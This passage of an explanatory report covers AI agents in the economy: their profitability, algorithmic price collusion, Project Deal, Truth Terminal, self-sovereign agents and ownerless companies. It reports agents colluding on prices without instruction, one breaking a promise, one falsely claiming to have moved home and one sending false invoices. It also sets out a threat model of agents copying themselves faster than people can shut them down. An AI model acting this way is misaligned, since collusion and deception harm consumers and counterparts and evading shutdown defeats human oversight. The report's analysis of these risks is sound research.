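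Cost is the remaining difficulty, and the freelance projects allow a rough calculation. A typical project is worth $200, but a few expensive ones raise the average to about $600. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project on running the model. Suppose Fable 5.2 spent all of that, and clients paid only for acceptable work. If it did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn an average of $248 per attempt, for a profit of $98. If all its successes were $200 projects, it would earn an average of $83 and lose $67. At Fable 5's success rate, it would have lost money in both cases.

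The calculation overstates the agent's prospects, because clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who failed three times out of five. It still suggests that the best models can nearly cover their costs with ordinary remote work, if somebody brings them the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. An agent may therefore do better to use a cheaper model for routine work and an expensive one only when it gets stuck.

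### A lasting barrier or a gap about to close?

Andon Labs thinks that models are close to running a profitable business, and there is good evidence for this. Fable's sales were at least 40% of what it needed, not counting the cost of the model. Within months, Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office, went from losing money to mostly avoiding loss-making weeks. The length of the software tasks that models can complete is still doubling every few months. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the time a project takes a person does not predict how hard it is for AI. The top score on that index has doubled about every three months, but this can't continue for much longer because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

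Commercial success may also arrive more suddenly than one would expect from the scores. A sale requires a good idea, a working website, a persuasive advert, a sensible price and prompt delivery. If an agent gets each of these right 80% of the time, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 95% each, it would get all five right 77% of the time. Epoch has seen this on a small scale with a simple chart-making task, which it dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step.

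Benjamin Todd found in October 2026 that most forecasters had underestimated AI. This is a good reason not to treat a three-day loss as evidence of a permanent limit, but it is weaker evidence that agents will soon make money. The Remote Labor Index is also weak evidence of future profits, because even a perfect score would not show that an agent could find its own clients.

Even if models become good at business, competition for advertising could remain a lasting barrier to their making money. Suppose 4% of clicks lead to a sale, and each sale leaves $50 after all costs except advertising. A click is then worth $2. If only one agent can run the business, it may get clicks for 50 cents and keep the difference. If a thousand agents can run it, they will bid against one another until a click costs nearly $2, and most of the profit will go to the company that sells the adverts. If every agent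 got better at selling, each click would be worth more, but its price would rise too.

Copies of the same few models are especially likely to compete in this way because they tend to have similar ideas. Thousands of people could ask for a business at the same time and get nearly the same one. Whoever owns something that agents can't easily copy, such as a trusted brand, a patent or loyal customers, would keep more of the profit. Skyfall's approach therefore has an advantage over MMM-Bench's, and firms that already have customers and use agents have a better chance of making a profit than an agent that starts from nothing.

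Distribution and trust also depend on other people's decisions. A better model can write a better advert, but it can't make Reddit admit bots or a grieving family trust a new website. Platforms could quickly loosen their rules if they found agents profitable, or tighten them if the spam continued. A fair test would need to run for a year, include the cost of using the model, and have people run some of the businesses on the same budget.

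If agents did learn to cover their costs, they could displace human competitors even while making little profit. An agent that sells funeral programmes for $5 a day more than it spends can stay in business indefinitely, while a designer earning that much would have to find other work.

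## Trading and pricing behaviour that nobody asked for

Sellers who compete hard for the same customers earn little, so an agent told to maximise profit has a reason to compete less. Most countries ban companies from agreeing to keep prices high, but prices can stay high without an agreement because each seller has learned that a price cut will start a price war. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and software can learn it from experience alone.

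### Two programs that learned not to undercut each other

The best-known demonstration used a much simpler kind of AI than a language model. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates. For every pair of prices in the last round and every price the program could charge next, the table estimated the profit that would follow in the long run. After each round the program corrected one entry:

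new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The number *α* controls how fast new experience replaces old, and *δ* controls how much future profit counts. The programs picked prices almost at random at first, but later they nearly always picked the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate with each other, and nobody told them how customers would react to prices.

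The market's competitive price was about $1.47, at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, was about $1.92. The programs usually settled somewhere in between, for example at $1.78. If each product costs $1 to make and 1,000 customers a day choose between the two or buy nothing, the study's demand formula gives these daily profits:

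| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| Both charge $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
| A cuts to $1.62, B stays at $1.78 | $355 | $236 |
| Both charge $1.54 | $250 | $250 |

Seller A can gain $32 in a day by cutting its price. To see why the programs did not do this, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging $1.78, the other program cut its price to about $1.54 in the next round, and the program that had been forced to cut charged about the same. Seller A therefore loses $73 the day after it gains $32, and it keeps losing money while prices recover. Recovery usually took five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the response made the price cut unprofitable.

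On average, the two programs earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, the programs could no longer punish a price cut, and most of the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs had learned a strategy and were not simply bad at competing.

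But they learned very slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than 19 months even if they changed prices every minute. Few shops would let a program experiment on their customers for that long.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations change their prices many times a day, and German stations must report every change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this data to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. There is no list of stations that bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most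 of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used differences in adoption between brands, on the theory that headquarters encourage their stations to buy the software. Adoption raised margins by about 15%, according to a summary by two of the researchers in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and did not rise if only some did.

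This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no local competitor, but their margins didn't increase. The timing also suggests weaker competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in an earlier draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as if the programs needed time to learn. Stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but not a price increase. In those areas prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

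The main weakness is that the researchers inferred who used the software and could not see how it worked. Neighbouring stations might have bought the same program from one company, which could have designed it to coordinate their prices. The researchers said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. The German study makes it likely that pricing software raised prices, but leaves open whether the software learned to do so by itself.

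### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need a year of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The prompt made maximising the user's long-run profit each agent's top priority. It did not mention retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also software. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw prices and its own sales from up to 100 past rounds, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not send messages, unlike the models in Andon Labs' vending machine contest, which agreed on drink prices by email.

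The agents' prices rose well above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected by how much. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given the first version earned close to a monopolist's profit, and some charged even more than a monopolist would. They already had the information that lower prices attract customers, since they gave it when asked. An August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

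To find out why, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered the price by about as much. But fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them. Actual retaliation was also mild, so the agents may have been avoiding a price war that was unlikely to happen. Under the wording that produced the highest prices, when one agent's price was $1 lower, the other's next price was only about 10 cents lower.

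Language models do not always keep prices high when they compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs ended up charging close to cost in this market. Language models that set one price per round and saw their rivals' past prices kept prices high. Prices fell towards cost when all the competing models instead received only a summary of results and chose, every 25 rounds, how often to charge each of several prices. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both stayed above cost.

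The agents also seem to need similar competitors in order to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which similar agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when some agents gave more weight to future profits than others, and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more sellers broke up the collusion, as did pitting a language model against an older learning program. Using models of different sizes did not, because one model led and the other followed.

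These results make the highest laboratory figures a poor guide to ordinary shops, because real markets contain many kinds of sellers. The risk is greater where a few sellers rent the same model, connect it to the same data and give it similar instructions. A small business that buys ready-made pricing software may do all three without knowing it.

Financial markets may have a similar problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

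Competition law is poorly prepared for this because it depends on finding an agreement. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions a company would not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise. Some economists have proposed that authorities examine the pricing rules in the software instead. That could work for a table of 3,375 numbers, but a language model contains no such rule. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, its answer was no. Authorities could test a seller's agent in a simulated market, but Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the simulation would have to copy the seller's whole set-up, including what information the agent receives and how often it changes its prices.

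### Loans and broken promises among six agents

The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulations, published in August 2026, had more freedom than agents that only set prices, and some of them lent one another energy or traded votes for work. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and stopped for good when it ran out. Every day the simulation offered three cybersecurity puzzles with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. A program checked the answers, and solving puzzles was the only way to create new energy.

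The prompt included an instruction to survive, but none to be honest, keep promises, share, cooperate or exploit one another. In six of the twelve main runs, the winner of an election decided which agents could work on each puzzle. In the other six, the winner had only a title, and the software assigned the work at random.

Of the 86 transfers in these twelve runs, 34 went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those were enough to cover it. In two of the runs, no agent gave anything away. The researchers counted a transfer as a loan only if the agents had discussed a debt and the recipient sent energy back within a day. In the main runs, 18 transfers qualified.

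Elected agents with real power gave themselves much more of the work than chance would have given them, and energy became less equally distributed. They also left fewer puzzles unassigned than the random system did. One candidate, A5, promised A4 a puzzle in return for support, won the election and gave the work to three other agents. A5 later admitted that it had broken its promise.

This economy was failing. In the main runs, the agents solved 62 of the 900 puzzles and earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of what they used on daily charges and model calls. They lasted 11 days on average, one day less than an agent that never called its model would have lasted. The loans moved energy between agents while the total shrank, and nothing in the results suggests that such a group could support itself.

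Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time, ran each change four times, and compared the results with four matched runs in which the agents made 41 transfers.

| Change | Transfers |
|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to survive | 46 |
| Replace political words with neutral symbols | 47 |
| Let agents continue after their energy runs out | 1 |

The rules of the simulation clearly mattered more than these words, but the choice of model mattered too. Half the runs used OpenAI's GPT models, and the rest used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When energy stopped mattering, transfers fell by 40, and 39 of those were in the two GPT runs. Promises of work rose from 9 to 36, entirely because of the two DeepSeek runs. Two runs per model are too few to establish how either generally behaves, but the rules alone can't explain why agents in the same situation behaved so differently.

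Training may explain this behaviour. Both kinds of model were trained on an enormous amount of human writing about debts, elections and favours, so they did not have to invent lending. Zhang and Shang never tested how much this contributed. Replacing the political words did not test it, since a model can recognise an election under another name. A better test would be to train a model on text with as much economic material removed as possible and put it in the same simulation.

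The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study learned to keep prices high without any training on human text. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, however, while GPT-4 did it within 300. Prior knowledge is the obvious explanation, though Fish and colleagues say it remains an open question what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. They also warn that future models will train on published antitrust cases and on papers like theirs, and may learn from them how to collude.

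### A market that people designed

In other experiments, researchers create the market themselves. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses one to make a group of limited agents solve problems together. At each step, agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the agent that completes the task collects a reward.

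Suppose a planner bids 2 units for the chance to start, a calculator then bids 3, and a checker bids 4 and submits the answer. The planner pays 2 and receives the calculator's 3, so it gains 1. The calculator pays 3 and receives the checker's 4, so it also gains 1. If the answer is right, the checker earns a reward of 10 and gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4. After enough losses it goes bankrupt, and the agents whose work it was buying lose a customer. The final reward eventually reaches the agents that made it possible, without a manager dividing it among them.

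Qi and colleagues also wrote the rules on rent, bankruptcy and replacement. The software sets the agents' bids for them. Each newcomer's bid starts slightly above those of its competitors, so that the newcomer gets at least one chance, and then never changes. The division of labour emerged only partly from trading, since the researchers began the mathematics test with agents already labelled as planners, executors and verifiers. The agents then became more specialised as successful ones produced variants of themselves and others went bankrupt.

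In the best run, the group's score on mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the 51.9% that the same model scored alone. The average across runs was 43.9%, so a typical group did worse than the single model, though that average is still respectable because each agent could write only short answers. Changing the rent or the size of the rewards lowered the scores further.

The researchers chose rules to encourage cooperation and adjusted the market until the agents cooperated. *Economy of Minds* therefore shows that people can steer groups of agents with incentives, but it is hardly evidence that economies appear unplanned. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that Su hopes future agents will propose changes to the rules themselves. If they did, it would be harder to tell which parts of the market people had designed.

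### Haggling on behalf of colleagues

Those agents traded invented money, but in December 2025 Anthropic let agents trade its employees' actual belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week, and could not consult the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and in one of them an agent bought a volunteer a snowboard identical to one the volunteer already owned.

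Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one. In that copy and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants did not know this.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, completed about two fewer deals than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

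The participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated deals by the two models as almost exactly equally fair. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. This is not very surprising, because the average participant took part in about five deals, so a weaker agent cost them roughly $14, and few people know exactly what a used bicycle is worth. The same disadvantage would matter much more when negotiating a salary or buying a house, and it might be just as hard to notice.

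Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. The data are too thin to be sure, because they are also compatible with aggressive buyers saving as much as $3 an item, which is more than buyers saved by using Opus. Anthropic notes that prompts did affect negotiations in another study, and Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence in the prompt could move prices a lot.

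The agents did some things nobody had told them to do. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. If so, this is a small, direct example of human writing shaping how an agent does business.

### Where the goals came from

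None of these experiments shows agents acquiring aims of their own, only finding ways to pursue the aims people gave them without being told how. Calvano and colleagues built profit into their programs' estimates, and Fish and colleagues put it in the prompt. The agents on Slack worked from their owners' wishes, and the agent that sent strangers false invoices was following an instruction to make money.

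Zhang and Shang's results come closest to an exception, because agents kept helping one another after the researchers removed the instruction to survive. But the simulation still stopped any agent that ran out of energy, so agents still needed energy to survive. When the researchers removed that need but kept the instruction, the agents almost stopped giving energy away but still competed for puzzles. They may have kept competing because developers train models to complete the tasks they are given. Evidence of an independent aim would have to be something different, such as an agent giving up profit, energy and its owner's approval for something that neither its instructions nor its training had encouraged.

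This limits what the experiments can support, but a driver who pays €2 more for a tank of petrol loses the same €2 whether or not the software had aims of its own. If the software's conduct depends on goals and surroundings that people supply, people can change its conduct by changing those, as Bichler and colleagues did when they gave agents less information and prices fell. But somebody has to notice the high prices and want them lower, and the owner of a petrol station has no reason to complain about a program that makes more money.

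## Agents that hold money, and companies without human owners

An agent that kept its own money and belonged to nobody would have no owner to switch it off, unlike a petrol station's pricing software. The best-known step toward such an agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that some people call the first AI millionaire.

### Where Truth Terminal's money came from

Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, built Truth Terminal on Llama, a freely available language model. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he gave it limited freedom to post on the social network X, where it often wrote about how ideas spread. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. That autumn its posts inspired a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. GOAT's total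 value reached $800 million, according to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*.

Andreessen gave Truth Terminal bitcoin, other people donated cryptocurrency too, and speculation in GOAT made the chatbot rich on paper. None of this was revenue from customers. A human celebrity who received tokens for promoting them would probably call it income, but Truth Terminal had no product it could sell again the next week. The $800 million figure is also misleading, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. Somebody with 1% of the tokens would have $8 million on paper, but could not sell them all at once without driving the price down.

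An agent with enough money can still keep running without any customers. If $1 million earned 4% a year, it would yield $769 a week. The hypothetical agent that checked websites for blind visitors cost $640 a week to run, so that interest could fund it indefinitely. A rich agent could therefore outlast the person or company it acts for, even if its business failed.

It is less clear how much the chatbot did for itself. IQ.wiki describes it as running its account without human involvement. But Protos reports that Ayrey credited it with creating a website and helping to register a domain name for GOAT when it had done neither. Qu and colleagues describe the chatbot as managing a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and the public record of payments does not show whether a person or a program used the key. If Ayrey kept a copy of the key, he could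 move the money himself.

Qu and colleagues cite a BBC headline from October 2025 that described the chatbot as "fighting to become a person". Since software cannot legally own anything, somebody has to hold such a fortune for it. A trust or foundation could do this under existing law, with human trustees who authorised the payments but had to spend the money on keeping the chatbot running.

### Has an agent paid its own way?

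In one promising report, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts in 2025. Its creator said it earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Qu and colleagues also mention a Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, that its maker says can run for about a dollar an hour. If the blogging agent had run on it nonstop, the model would have cost $168 for the week, leaving $32 for all other expenses. This is a guess based on one good week, and the websites that pay for such posts could easily stop paying.

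In 2026 an agent called Manfred reportedly filed its own company papers and opened a crypto wallet, but it could not yet trade properly, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. A company also needs an income. The OpenLife agents ran on budgets from the researchers, and Skyfall reported its businesses' revenue but not their profits.

So there is no good evidence that any agent covered its full costs for long in 2026. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April that fully self-funding, independent agents did not yet exist. One reason they gave was that agents did poorly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but the best score has since risen so much that this reason is already out of date.

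### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs to run and can plan and act online without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
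| 2 | Hold funds and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3 | Continue as a series of copies on different hosts | People shut down copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code when conditions change | As at level 3, but a countermeasure may soon stop working |

Ownerless operation can begin at level 2, but an agent at that level is easy to stop because it runs in one place.

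The condition for level 3 is

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where *λ_spawn* is the rate at which new copies start running and *λ_takedown* is the rate at which people shut them down. This makes survival possible, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that each copy produces three more a year on average and that people shut copies down at a rate of two a year each. If these events happen at random, a line that starts with a single copy still has a two-thirds chance of dying out, because the first copy may disappear before it has produced any others. With ten copies at the start, the chance is under 2%. That figure assumes that shutdowns are independent of one another. If all ten depend on one company's model, the company can stop them all in an afternoon.

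Copying an unprofitable agent also doesn't make it profitable. Ten copies of an agent that loses $40 a week lose $400 a week in total, and more if they compete for the same customers.

Qu and colleagues consider who would get the money. Each copy might keep its own earnings, all the copies might share a wallet with the developer, or each might keep what it needs and pay part of the surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. That seems right, and it would help investigators, who can trace payments to a person. The agents they describe would keep whatever broad goal the developer gave them, such as survival or steady revenue. They exclude agents that rewrite their own goals, a problem they regard as poorly understood.

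### Objections and replies

One of the five objections Qu and colleagues answer is that developers have little reason to build something they can't control. They reply that websites often suspend agents or change their rules, so an agent that depends on no single company may earn more reliably. This is a good argument for spreading an agent across several suppliers but a poor one for giving it away, since a developer gains nothing from income the agent keeps. Their more convincing reply is that some people release things as experiments, as the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web did, and that only a few people would need to do this with an agent.

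They concede that poor earnings explain why no such agents exist yet, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that running costs are falling. Falling costs also help an agent's competitors, though, and may lower the price of what it sells. An agent would be harder to dismiss if it could pause during bad months at almost no cost, or if it had received a gift like Truth Terminal's.

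Others expect cloud companies and governments to prevent self-sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues say that central control affects how common these agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably true, but it still leaves central control with a lot of influence. The companies that run the strongest models can refuse to serve an agent, and an agent that has to hide from them will probably have weaker tools than its competitors.

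The reply about legal liability has a similar weakness. Qu and colleagues argue that the law assumes an identifiable owner, and that people driven by curiosity, ideology or malice may ignore the law. But an agent needs a host, a model and a way to exchange its money, and the companies that supply these can usually be located. Legal pressure on them could deter a developer who isn't afraid of being sued.

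Even if such agents are rare, they could be a security problem. Qu and colleagues compare them to early computer viruses and networks of hijacked computers, which began as curiosities but did lasting damage. They worry that an agent seeking steady revenue might find that fraud pays better than honest work, and a handful of skilful fraudsters can do a lot of harm. The economic effect would be smaller. A thousand agents that each earned $50,000 a year would take in $50 million in total, too little to affect most people's wages. Automated companies with ordinary owners could affect far more people, because they can use banks, courts and the best models openly.

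### A company whose last member leaves

An agent might not have to hide if it could control a company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to arrange this using a limited liability company, or LLC, a common form of business in the United States. Its owners are its *members*, and a contract called the *operating agreement* sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps. Suppose that a programmer wants her translation service to continue without her:

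1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue. The software therefore directs something that has most of a person's commercial powers, though it is not itself a person in law. It need not be intelligent. A simple program that holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive would be enough. It does need a way to hire a lawyer, because a court can rule against a company that fails to answer a lawsuit. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

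Step 4 is the controversial one. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, argued that courts would not let a company continue after its only member had left, because doing so would defeat the statutes' purpose even if it fitted their wording. Also, under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC ordinarily dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, so the plan depends partly on whether the operating agreement can override that rule.

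Bayern replies that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole, and now nobody thinks it strange. As a fallback, he suggests that the programmer form two companies, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both, so that neither is ever without a member. Statutes on traditional corporations prevent companies from voting such circular shareholdings, but LLC statutes typically don't. Alternatively, a person can remain a member under an operating agreement that makes it practically impossible to overrule the software. Bayern thinks one willing state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that formed it.

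His argument is strongest as a prediction about what people could get away with. A court can't rule until somebody sues, and nobody has much reason to sue a translation service that delivers on time and pays its bills. But if the service ruined a customer's business, the customer would sue, and a judge could then ask who was behind it. A state can also seek to dissolve a company that breaks the rules. An ownerless company might therefore last for years if it stayed harmless, but its legal form might be much less useful once it did damage.

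Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds this alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns that software could use companies to conceal what it is while accumulating wealth. Governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which have no human in control. A company can also move quickly to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for its fees. Scherer's judges could not strike down an arrangement they never heard about, though people who deal with the company may ask more questions than the state does.

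### Delaware's proposal and the laws against AI personhood

Recent events in Delaware support LoPucki's point about competition. The state is home to more than 2 million companies, whose taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. In 2026 a state committee drafted a bill to create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of company that an agent would manage. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware.

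She and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, set out the plan in *Fortune*. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay had argued that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI from running a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning such businesses would fail and drive them offshore, so it is better to give them a legal identity that courts can reach. An AIC would keep a log of its activities and tell its business partners that it was an experiment. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would last 30 months and exclude banking.

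An AIC would have one owner, called its member, which could be a person or another company. The member would have to give it adequate capital but would not normally owe its debts. If the committee accepted $50,000 as adequate and the agent caused $1 million of damage, the victims could collect only what was left of the $50,000, and the member would keep any profits already paid out. This protection would not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking or activities that the member should have known were outside the company's purpose, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). An honest member who failed to foresee what the software would do would still be protected.

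Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous. Ann Lipton, who writes for a business law blog, has questioned whether it would protect owners as intended. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned of possible federal legislation. In *Delaware AIC*, Stan (2026) objects that one of the plan's two public authors would help run it and the other heads the firm developing it.

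Secrecy is another weakness. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say they want to test AI businesses "in daylight", but Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the draft would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The trial is supposed to inform other lawmakers, and it will be less useful if they can't see the results. The state legislature had not received the bill by 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware expects it in 2027.

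Other states are moving the opposite way. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature had passed another by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved one 94 to 2. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A Kentucky legislator proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

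The Idaho and Utah laws may do less than their sponsors hope. They prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, but under Bayern's method the legal person is the company. A bill in Ohio would also deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. That would address Bayern's method more directly, although it might still be hard to apply to a Delaware company that does business in Ohio.

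*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the laws on different grounds. It counts bills in twelve states and argues that legislatures should not try to settle whether AI can be conscious, a question on which experts disagree. It is undecided about personhood, which might give agents a reason to behave well but might also help them accumulate resources and power. The bills are right that software is not currently a legal person. When it causes harm, courts look for people or companies to hold responsible. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot, without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot itself could be sued.

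### Banks, wallets and the need for a name

Even a legally sound ownerless company would have trouble opening a bank account. Banks have to check who their customers are, and for a company this generally includes identifying a person who controls it. The translation service could no longer name one. Registering a company may also require a person. Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez thinks an agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because of the "human touches" in the process. Bayern's method avoids that problem because a human founder does the paperwork, but she can't answer a bank's questions after she leaves.

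Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency because a wallet requires only a key to use. Some services that sell access to language models or rent out computers already accept cryptocurrency. The payment standard x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, makes small purchases easier. A website responds to a program's request with a price, and the program pays from a wallet without opening an account. The standard does not require a person to approve the payment, though a seller can still ask who the customer is.

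Google's AP2 is designed for agents that shop on somebody's behalf. The user signs a digital *mandate*, a record of what the agent may buy, which helps settle any later dispute about who authorised the purchase. Qu and colleagues cite both systems as examples of how machines could pay without human involvement. This is true of AP2 only at the moment of purchase, because a person must already have signed the mandate.

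An agent that can use only cryptocurrency also loses many customers. Every sale in Andon Labs' contest came through Google adverts, which the agents bought with bank cards that people had arranged for them. People willing to pay an anonymous program in cryptocurrency probably include an unusual number who want something illegal, which adds to Qu and colleagues' worry about crime.

The law can also sometimes reach an agent's money, even though nobody can switch off the wallet itself. Agents are likely to hold much of their money in *stablecoins*, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar, and the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. An agent could hold bitcoin instead, but a fall in the price might then leave it unable to pay its host.

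### Who should pay for the damage

Suppose the translation service keeps running after its founder dies and mistranslates the dose on a medicine label, causing $300,000 of harm. It has $20,000 in its wallet.

| Remedy | Who would pay | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registration to a responsible person | The founder's estate | Her heirs may have spent the money, or a court may decide she could not have foreseen the mistake |
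| Seizable assets | The company | The victims get at most $20,000 |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The policy lapses if the agent stops paying |
| Residual liability | Those who enabled the service or profited from it | They may refuse to serve useful agents as well as dangerous ones |

Hadfield and Koh discuss the first two. Registration would link each agent that signs contracts to a person or organisation responsible for what it does. They point out that the law rarely blames people for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and usually holds a principal responsible only for acts within an agent's authority. When the instruction is as general as "make $1 million", it is hard to say what lies outside that authority, and new liability rules would have to settle this.

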